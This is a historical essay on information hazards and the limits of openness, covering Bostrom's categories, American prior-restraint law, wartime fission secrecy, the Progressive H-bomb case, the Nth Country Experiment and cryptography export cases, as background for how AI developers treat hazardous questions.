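# Open information and hazardous assistance: where the line ran before generative AI, and whether it is holding

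## Openness as the default, and the ways of departing from it

True information can help people do harm. A paper on how a virus spreads may help someone make a vaccine or start an epidemic, and a description of a software flaw helps both the engineer who repairs it and the thief who exploits it. Long before chatbots, scientists, judges, editors and website owners had to decide case by case what to do with such material, and they usually chose openness. The main exception was narrow and covered information that could help someone kill very large numbers of people in a single incident. AI developers now face the same choice whenever a model receives a question about toxins or malware. Judging whether they have kept the old exception or widened it requires knowing what it covered.

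The usual term for the problem, "information hazard", comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False information can also hurt people, but the definition excludes it.

Bostrom's catalogue is broad enough to include film spoilers, but three of its entries matter most for dangerous knowledge. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises when a well-prepared person can work out the details from the general idea, or merely from the news that somebody has made it work. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the potent facts among those already public, which spares an adversary a long search. People who defend a publication often argue that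 its contents were already public, and the attention hazard is the standard reply. Censors can create the same hazard, because a ban also draws attention to the material. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

"Dual use" has two senses. In export law, it describes technology with both civil and military applications, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) uses it this way. Writers on research ethics use it more broadly. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, calls information dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The wider sense is the useful one when the worry is what a private person might do with a fact.

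### Publication and assistance

Publication puts information before everyone. Assistance is help given to a particular person with a particular task.

A university chemistry textbook may name some poisonous compounds and explain how they act on the body. Its readers include medical students, factory inspectors, worried parents and, if enough copies are printed, perhaps a murderer. The author will never learn which reader is which. But suppose a man tells a chemist that he means to poison his business partner and asks which compound to use, and the chemist reads him the relevant paragraph from the same textbook. Almost everyone would judge the chemist more harshly than the author, even though the information was already published.

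The chemist knew the purpose, and there was no crowd of innocent readers to benefit from the answer. The chemist also did some of the poisoner's work, by picking one paragraph out of nine hundred pages, and could have gone on to answer his follow-up questions and correct his mistakes. (How much such help adds to what a library offers, when so much laboratory skill comes only with practice, is a separate question and a partly measurable one.)

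Many real cases fall between the textbook's author and the chemist. A chatbot answers one person at a time, as the chemist did, but its developer usually knows as little about that person as the author knows about a reader. So neither the law of publishing nor the ordinary judgement about accomplices applies to chatbots without further argument.

### Why publish at all

The case for openness starts from the premise that science corrects itself only when scientists can read one another's work. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson argued that publication lets other scientists verify or debunk a finding, build on it and avoid repeating it. The National Academies' *Information Restriction and Control Regimes*, a chapter written after the anthrax letters of 2001, repeats the panel's argument and applies it to biology.

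Another premise is that defenders learn from what is public. Cryptographers hold that only the key of a well-designed cipher needs to be secret, and that everyone should be free to attack the algorithm so that somebody finds and fixes its flaws. In biology, the National Academies feared that vague controls on "sensitive" work could drive good researchers away from the study of infectious disease, on which defence against biological weapons relies.

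The remaining premise concerns officials. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Douglas wrote that government secrecy is anti-democratic, "perpetuating bureaucratic errors". The essayist Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, added that officials have a motive for secrecy, because people who rise through a culture of secrets owe their standing to their access to secrets and so naturally see danger in publication.

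If these premises are right, anyone who wants to restrict information should have to prove the need, but it does not follow that everything should be published. The premise about self-correction covers findings that other scientists will test, and it lends little support to publishing step-by-step recipes. The premise about defenders assumes that they can act in time, which is more plausible when a software maker can repair a flaw than when a population faces a new virus. Publishing a pathogen's genome also does not expose any official's mistakes. Wasil and colleagues stress that a laboratory can release a withheld result later, but nobody can recall a published one.

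Bostrom does not settle how to weigh free inquiry against its hazards. He suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry is itself an information hazard, because norms of truthful reporting are fragile and convenient exceptions would erode them over time. That prediction can be tested against the historical record.

### The presumption against prior restraint

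Two rules put the general argument into practice in the United States. One limits what the government may stop people from printing, and the other governs research the government funds.

A prior restraint is a legal order or licence rule that stops speech before publication, unlike a libel judgment, which punishes it afterwards. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota law of 1925 let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis. In nine issues in the autumn of 1927, the paper had alleged that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, and that the police chief neglected his duty and took part in graft. The trial court permanently barred the owner from publishing anything of the kind, under that title or any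 other.

The Supreme Court reversed, and said its decision did not depend on whether the charges were true. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes objected to the procedure, because a publisher who must convince a judge that he is accurate and has good motives, or else stop printing, is working under a censor. Officials he has wronged can still sue him for libel.

Hughes briefly listed some exceptions. A government at war might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of soldiers. His other exceptions were obscenity and incitement to violence. He gave no test for identifying more. Later cases did little to clarify the doctrine, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*.

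Forty years after *Near*, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled four days after hearing argument. In a short unsigned opinion, it held that any prior restraint meets a "heavy presumption" against its validity, which the government had not overcome. The justices gave differing reasons in separate opinions. Hugo Black and Douglas thought that no court could ever enjoin the news. William Brennan accepted "a single, extremely narrow class of cases", in which the government proves that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a transport already at sea. He left open whether the class might extend in peacetime to information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust".

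Potter Stewart asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". He and Byron White both voted for the newspapers, although Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage.

Those votes show how demanding the rule is, but it covers less than its reputation suggests. It binds only the government, so an editor who turns down an article, or a company whose model declines a question, imposes no prior restraint in the legal sense. White added that a government that fails to get an injunction may still prosecute afterwards. The exception also depends on how quickly and certainly the harm follows, so it fits troopships better than science. An enemy can act on a sailing date within the week. A weapon design hurts nobody until a reader has found the materials,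 learned the skills and decided to kill, possibly years later, so the harm does not follow "immediately", however many people might die. A federal judge faced this difficulty in 1979, when a magazine planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb.

### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using American science to strengthen its military. Physics Today reported that the government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested, and a few censored themselves. Corson's panel, which the Defense Department had co-sponsored, concluded that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

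President Reagan set federal policy on the openness of research in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary work and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency sees a need for control, it must classify the work, and it must consider classification before awarding the grant. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

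Under the directive, research is either classified or open, with no third category for a paper that merely makes an official uneasy. But the directive covers only federally funded work, and its clause about statutes leaves room for export law. Physics Today called the agencies' power to review research already in progress a loophole. The National Academies explain that officials cannot classify what people discover outside government laboratories and contracts, except for nuclear weapons data and certain patent applications.

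Pressure for a middle category, "sensitive but unclassified", has recurred. A 1999 Energy Department list of sensitive subjects included genome sequences and vaccines where they related to chemical or biological agents. In 2002 the Defense Department drafted a rule that would have required researchers to get its approval before discussing or publishing any unclassified findings from military-sponsored work. It withdrew the draft after heavy criticism.

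The directive is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) concludes that its framework has largely persisted, and that newer "research security" rules mostly concern researchers' foreign relationships rather than their findings. COGR (2025), an association of American research universities, reported that the Defense Department had reaffirmed the policy that August. Mayer Brown nevertheless sees growing strain on the policy's central premise that open universities are a strategic advantage. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes American research as open and, in the same passage, proposes to bar high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, from fundamental-research funding.

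These newer conditions concern the loss of advantage to rival states. Directive 189 was not written with individual poisoners in mind, so its survival is little evidence of how Americans would treat information useful to one. The Congressional Research Service points out that biology already has separate controls that apply even to fundamental research.

### The instruments

Someone who wants to hold information back has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Wasil and colleagues make this point about AI laboratories, which can choose what to release, when, and to whom. Many other fields use the same methods.

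| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Classification | The government marks information secret, and only cleared people who need it may see it. |
| Export licence | A sender needs permission to give controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the country. |
| Voluntary withholding | An author, editor or company keeps back all or part of a result without a legal order. |
| Delay | Publication waits for a repair, a review or a set date. |
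| Punishment after the fact | The publisher goes ahead and may face a court later. |
| Control of funding | A funder refuses to pay for certain work or attaches conditions to the money. |
| Trusted access | Vetted people receive what the public does not. |

Some of these are weaker than they look. Export controls exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication, so they largely do not apply to university laboratories. Voluntary review can be very light. Of the 13,929 manuscripts that the American Society for Microbiology's journals received in 2002, 313 got special screening because they dealt with listed dangerous agents, and two went on to the full publication board, according to the National Academies.

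Export licences and trusted access depend on who is asking as well as on what the information is, so they are closer to the chemist's situation than to the textbook author's. They also take a lot of work, because somebody has to find out who the recipient is.

### A mostly American record

Most of the documented cases are American, which limits what we can conclude from them, because the Constitution forbids restraints that other democracies permit. In *Near*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted James Madison on the contrast with Britain, where the press was protected from the executive but not from the legislature. An American court may allow publication because of the First Amendment, the guarantee of free speech and a free press, even when some of the judges, like Stewart and White, do not think publication is entirely safe.

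The record is also skewed towards cases that became public. Secrets that were kept and papers that their authors withheld left no court files, so American practice was probably somewhat less open than its famous cases suggest. Still, the American default has mattered well beyond the United States, because a ban in Paris or Delhi achieves little once a journal in Washington has printed the method.

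## Nuclear weapons and information secret from birth

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the rule that American officials cannot classify what a private citizen works out alone. Federal law restricts knowledge about them because of its subject, from the moment anyone thinks of it. Before Congress passed any such law, physicists had tried to keep this knowledge secret by agreement.

### The fission papers

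In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had escaped to England from Nazi persecution, began to think about an element whose atoms would each give off two particles when hit by one. These could strike other atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), uses letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to control the danger. In 1935 Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. The leading British physicists were unused to the idea of scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

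In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Szilard, now in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. "Nuts!" Fermi replied. Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions. Szilard next wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. As Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found that fission released neutrons. Joliot's team did not answer, and in March 1939 it published the finding that fission does release them.

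The Columbia group had the same result. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller wanted to withhold it. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing. On 31 March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris to propose that authors still submit papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay publication and the manuscripts go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he went along with the plan.

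Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he could not believe that everyone would honour an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. He and his colleagues also expected that papers circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken news report that Americans had already announced the neutron result further weakened the case for secrecy. *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April, and scientists in Britain and Germany were soon warning their governments about uranium.

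The plan revived a year later, one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own reactor calculations in February 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that a reactor could use it. Szilard remembered that Fermi "really lost his temper" at the suggestion that he keep the measurement secret. Fermi agreed only after George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to. Louis Turner of Princeton put off publishing his prediction that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But that June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection to fission.

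Voluntary withholding needed someone who could see the whole field. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, got himself made chairman of a subcommittee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates Breit's proposal to April 1940; Weart puts it in early June.) The members commented on the papers by post, released those they thought harmless and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. The government took no part in the arrangement. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they had no established reputations.

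The strongest evidence that the silence mattered is Fermi's unpublished measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. German physicists measured this later in 1940, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart writes only that publishing Fermi's number "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

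But people noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. TIME reported during the war that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that fission had vanished from American, British and German journals. He had drawn the right conclusion, according to *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, a letter in Physics Today. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) that the moratorium hid the details but gave away "the high-order bit", that the area was worth pursuing in wartime. He says this is arguably what convinced the Soviet government. Espionage seems a more likely cause, since *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes intelligence reports on the British and American efforts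 reaching Moscow soon after June 1941, well before Flerov wrote. Still, Flerov's inference is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and the censorship created it.

### Restricted data

After Hiroshima, Congress took over the task of controlling atomic information. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technology. In *Security Classification of Information*, classification specialist Arvin Quist explains that legislators could not find a workable line between the two, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 made them favor tighter control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The 1954 Act explicitly added weapon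 design.

Ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns or controls and that an official has decided is sensitive. Restricted data is defined by its content alone, so a private inventor's notes fall under the definition as soon as they exist. Officials call such information "born classified". The rationale is that a new discovery in this field might be too important for the country to wait for a decision. The Act forbids passing the idea to people without clearance, but not having it. Quist points out that an inventor who lacks clearance might not even be allowed to keep his own work.

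That is much broader than an exception for weapons of mass killing, because it also covers power stations. The 1946 Act let officials release data only if publication would not "adversely" affect national security. Congress loosened this test in 1954 to help an American nuclear industry. Since then the test, now in *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, has been whether officials can publish the data "without undue risk".

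The government has seldom used the rule against private parties, and most of them complied. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the government's request. Under regulations issued in 1998, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy can decide that privately produced information is restricted data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes. In practice, then, a private idea is not quite secret from birth, because the government has to notice it first.

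### The H-bomb article

*The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, is the only private party that Quist records the government taking to court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for the magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine maintained that a diligent searcher could find all the article's information in public sources. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the text to the Energy Department and asked officials to check its accuracy. They answered that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued on 8 March.

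District Judge Warren had to decide whether to impose a prior restraint. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he conceded that the magazine's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a thermonuclear weapon takes a large industry and a staff of gifted scientists: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But Warren found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and Bethe, whose own article officials had cut in 1950, swore that the design was not in the open literature. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

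The judge compared the consequences of two possible mistakes. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the error later, just as people can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator. If he wrongly allowed publication, the result could be a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He called this difference the "disparity of risk", and he saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

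The argument is powerful, but it compares the sizes of two harms and barely accounts for their likelihood, so it would apply to almost any subject that could lead to a catastrophe. Warren also had to meet Justice Stewart's requirement that the harm be "immediate". He reasoned that a modern nuclear war could begin without warning, so publishing the design resembled publishing troop movements. But that concerns how fast a country can launch a bomb it already has. The statute gave Warren a stronger basis for his ruling, because Congress had passed no comparable law covering the Pentagon Papers.

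The judge tried to avoid ruling by offering the parties a panel of weapons scientists and journalists to mediate. That failed, and he issued the injunction, which, as far as he knew, was the first of its kind in American history.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes how the secret became public. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn listing published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word ruling, "Dismissed".

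So no higher court ever ruled on whether Congress may make a citizen's own ideas secret, or whether a ban on publishing a weapon design can meet the test for a prior restraint. Legal scholars, including Eugene Volokh, still use the case in their arguments, but its only public ruling that gives reasons is a trial judge's preliminary one.

### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government had also argued that it could censor information from public sources if, "when drawn together", the information threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Quist takes up the general question in *Classification of Compilations of Information*. He thinks a list of the titles of unclassified reports should stay unclassified, because any adversary can hire a clerk to compile one. He relies on what classifiers call the keystone principle, which holds that if a compilation is secret, at least one of its parts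 must be secret too. By that principle, if the list is dangerous, at least one of the titles was wrongly left unclassified.

When an expert picks out the reliable facts and discards the wrong ones, the selection is itself new information, and Quist accepts that officials may classify it if it reveals a secret. This is the best version of the government's case against Morland, and Warren more or less adopted it when he stressed the skill the article had required.

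The value of classifying a compilation depends on the adversary being unable to make the same selection. Quist tells classifiers to assume a reader who is highly qualified and knows everything already released, and classifying a compilation protects very little against such a reader. It protects more against a country with few physicists. But a country too weak to find the right facts in a library, which would gain the most from the article, probably also lacks the industry to build a hydrogen bomb.

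Warren supported his claim that the facts were hard to assemble by noting that only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American one. That proves little, because by his own account a country also needed the industry to build a bomb, and some countries may not have wanted one. Meanwhile, a freelance writer had assembled the facts, and Hansen and the Argonne physicists did the same within months. The Argonne letter added a reading list, which is a nearly pure example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. That hazard was real, but by then too many people were able to create it.

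Some later courts have been more receptive to the argument. In 1982 a federal appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for its 168 major combat units, although an Army regulation had described the rating of any single unit as unclassified. One federal regulation, *§ 1203.302*, permits classification when a compilation reveals a relationship that the separate items do not. But the ruling and the regulation concern files the government already holds, and the power to withhold a list is much smaller than the power to forbid a citizen to make one.

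### The Nth Country Experiment

More than a decade before Morland's article, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, secretly tested how far a newcomer could get with the open literature. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the next, unknown country to want a bomb. Under the rules given in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), a few capable physicists with no weapons background were to design a "credible" nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield, using only unclassified sources.

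David Dobson and David Pipkorn began half-time in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined in 1965. All three had new doctorates, in atomic, solid-state and low-temperature physics, and Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. They could ask the laboratory for calculations or the results of imaginary experiments, but only in writing, so that nobody's reactions could steer them. They still picked up hints. A department secretary once hurried to collect seminar notices that had gone out before officials had declassified them, and the physicists concluded that the seminar's subject must matter to the laboratory, reasoning as Flerov had about the journals.

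Participants in the Nth Country Experiment used library books but still needed security clearances, because whatever they worked out would be restricted data. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) records a joke that the proper marking for their briefing was "Unclassified-Restricted Data".

They submitted a design after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of the two known types of fission bomb, partly because it was more interesting. The laboratory "tested" the design on paper in April 1967. Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) concluded that three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge "could design a working atom bomb".

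The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, disagrees. Censors have blacked out most of the evaluation, but the remaining text shows that Livermore's reviewers got different numbers from the designers' and wrote that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted". Wellerstein suspects a yield of a few kilotons at most, though he calls this a hunch. Documents that the National Security Archive (2025) has since published give the designers some support. Frank told officials in 1968 that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department notice described the design as "workable". But these judgements came from the organisers and their audience, and the calculations behind them are still secret.

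Even a complete success would be limited evidence. Under the rules, the physicists assumed that they could make any material in any shape, which removed the hardest part of the job. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. Wellerstein notes that the study concerned governments, which want a dependable weapon, whereas a terrorist might settle for a much smaller explosion.

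### Materials and time

One objection to guarding designs is that they were never the main obstacle. Livermore estimated that a reactor and plutonium processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year, and need several hundred staff. Three person-years of design work is very little by comparison. The National Security Archive still calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to new nuclear powers, although it thinks design information deserves special protection. Frank added that a stolen blueprint conveys some basic facts, but that understanding is much harder to transfer.

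Warren replied that time matters even when secrecy will eventually fail. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equation, and that nobody noticed for about a year. An article that corrects such an error saves a rival that year. The carbon measurement of 1940 is a better example than any Warren gave, because it was relevant to obtaining the material. Knowledge of an easier route to plutonium or enriched uranium weakens the barrier that the objection relies on. This is a good reason for the law to cover the production of nuclear material as well as bomb designs, but it does much less to justify an injunction against Morland, whose article explained the bomb and supplied none of the industry needed to build it.

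Delay also helps almost entirely in contests between states. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought a terrorist group could build a bomb only if it was "really technically savvy" and had "a lot of resources". The Federation of American Scientists warned Warren in 1979 that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict between secrecy and public debate. Congress had written its rule only for atomic energy, and more than twenty years after the case, Quist still described "born classified" information as unique to that field.

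## Cryptography and whether publishing code is speech

American officials came closer in cryptography than in any other field to winning a second rule like the one for atomic energy. Governments had the science of codes largely to themselves for centuries, but in the 1970s universities and companies took it up, partly because banks had begun to move money by computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, then tried to limit what these newcomers published. Officials treated the work first as a munition and later as a machine, while the researchers said it was speech.

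### The Meyer letter

In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a method that lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a line anyone can tap. Hellman's group planned to present more work at a symposium at Cornell in October 1977. By then the group had angered the NSA, according to Stanford CIS, a centre at the university's law school.

That summer Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society behind the symposium, warning that the talks might expose the speakers and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. Mitchel Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the IEEE went ahead and the government did nothing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby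 Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own. But the letter led Stanford's lawyers to tell one graduate student that the university might not pay for his legal defence, though it would pay for a professor's, so his adviser gave the talk.

The State Department's munitions list covered tanks and radar, but also cryptographic devices and unclassified "technical data" about them. Disclosing such data to a foreigner counted as an export, so even a lecture could be an arms export. A federal appeals court observed that the definition of technical data was loose enough to include the basic principles of the diesel engine, since army trucks have diesel engines. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, describes a Justice Department memorandum of May 1978 that called the rules unconstitutional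 insofar as they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The memorandum was not binding, and the State Department kept the rules.

The government also tried to control cryptography research through patents and grants. When George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, officials lifted both orders in 1978. In 1980 Inman objected to two grant proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had submitted to the National Science Foundation, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. The Foundation funded both men, but it required Adleman to withhold potentially classifiable results for up to sixty days while officials reviewed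 them.

### Voluntary review

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened a Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA wanted a law making it a crime to publish, without a licence, cryptographic work "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". Such a law would have been close to the atomic rule. The group declined to endorse it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

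It proposed a voluntary system instead. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the recommendations. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

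Sources disagree about how well the system worked. Pierce thought it had failed, and repeated a 1982 judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. But according to Wallerstein, the NSA had already handled about 46 papers by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. It saw a security problem in two, and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. Two decades later, the National Academies found that cryptographers still often sent the agency their papers, and that many considered this good citizenship. The later evidence is better, and the system seems to have lasted despite its early unpopularity.

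The voluntary review system's success is only limited evidence that such systems work, because the NSA asked for so little. The agency worried that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it had no power to stop one. The system also suited cryptography, which then had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another and whose work the NSA understood. By the time the National Academies considered the same idea for biology, the American Society for Microbiology's journals alone were publishing 6,000 papers a year.

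### A book and a disk

Home computers made the dispute harder, because a few pages of text could now do the work of a cipher machine and anyone with a modem could send them abroad. Philip Zimmermann, a software developer, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting e-mail. It spread over the internet, and he became the target of a criminal investigation, which prosecutors dropped in 1996 without charging him. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit led to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), put Zimmermann's account into evidence as an example of how officials were suppressing publication.

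Philip Karn, another software developer, ran a cleaner test of the rules. In February 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several ciphers. Source code is a program as a programmer writes it, in a language such as C; software called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The department said it had no jurisdiction over the book. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same code. The department called the disk a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, so he sued.

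Karn lost in the District Court for the District of Columbia (*Karn v. US Dept. of State*, 1996). Judge Charles Richey was willing to assume that source code is speech, but he focused on the government's reason for controlling it. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their messages, not to suppress any idea on the disk. Richey therefore applied a lenient test from a 1968 case about burning draft cards, which asks whether the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it must. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code elsewhere, but Richey refused to consider this because he thought it was a foreign policy matter for the President. Karn had also conceded that typing or scanning code from a book takes more time and effort than loading it from a disk, and Richey thought this was enough to make it rational to treat the book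 and the disk differently.

An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the rules had changed, without reversing Richey.

The distinction between printed code and code on a disk has some basis, because a disk does part of the reader's work, as the chemist did for the poisoner by finding the right paragraph. But the disk only saves some typing, and that matters least to a foreign government, which can hire someone to type the code.

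### Bernstein's case

Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, partly to make fun of the regulations. The munitions list covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which scramble data so that nobody can work back from the output to the input. Bernstein thought this absurd, since a programmer could easily build a cipher around a hash function, and he used Snuffle to show how. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function itself, so it could not encrypt anything as it stood.

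In 1992, while a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption code and a paper explaining the mathematics. He later added instructions in English. Officials told him he needed a licence for all of it. They exempted the paper in June 1995, four months after he sued.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the Northern District of California ruled for him in April 1996, refusing to dismiss the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the civil-liberties group that backed the suit, announced it as the first ruling that source code is speech under the First Amendment. EFF (1996) quotes her as finding "no meaningful difference" between a high-level computer language and German or French. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing of encryption software was an unlawful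 prior restraint.

By then President Clinton had moved control of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. His order told officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than its "informational value". Patel had to start again with the new rules, which exempted printed code but covered the same code on a disk or website. Officials also kept the right to control printed code that a scanner could easily read. In the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1997), she wrote that the government's lawyers had conceded the exemption for print would hinder only "the more inept" foreigners. She found this baffling, since the people most dangerous to the country were the most likely to make the effort to convert printed code.

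Patel struck down these rules too, because of how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had to decide within 90 days, unless they referred the case to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. It rested on the licensing procedure and on the way cryptographers use source code, and she gave no opinion on whether object code counts as expression. Judge Myron Bright joined her but also saw merit in the dissent. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) said the opinion represented "essentially" one judge's views and advised companies to keep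 applying for licences.

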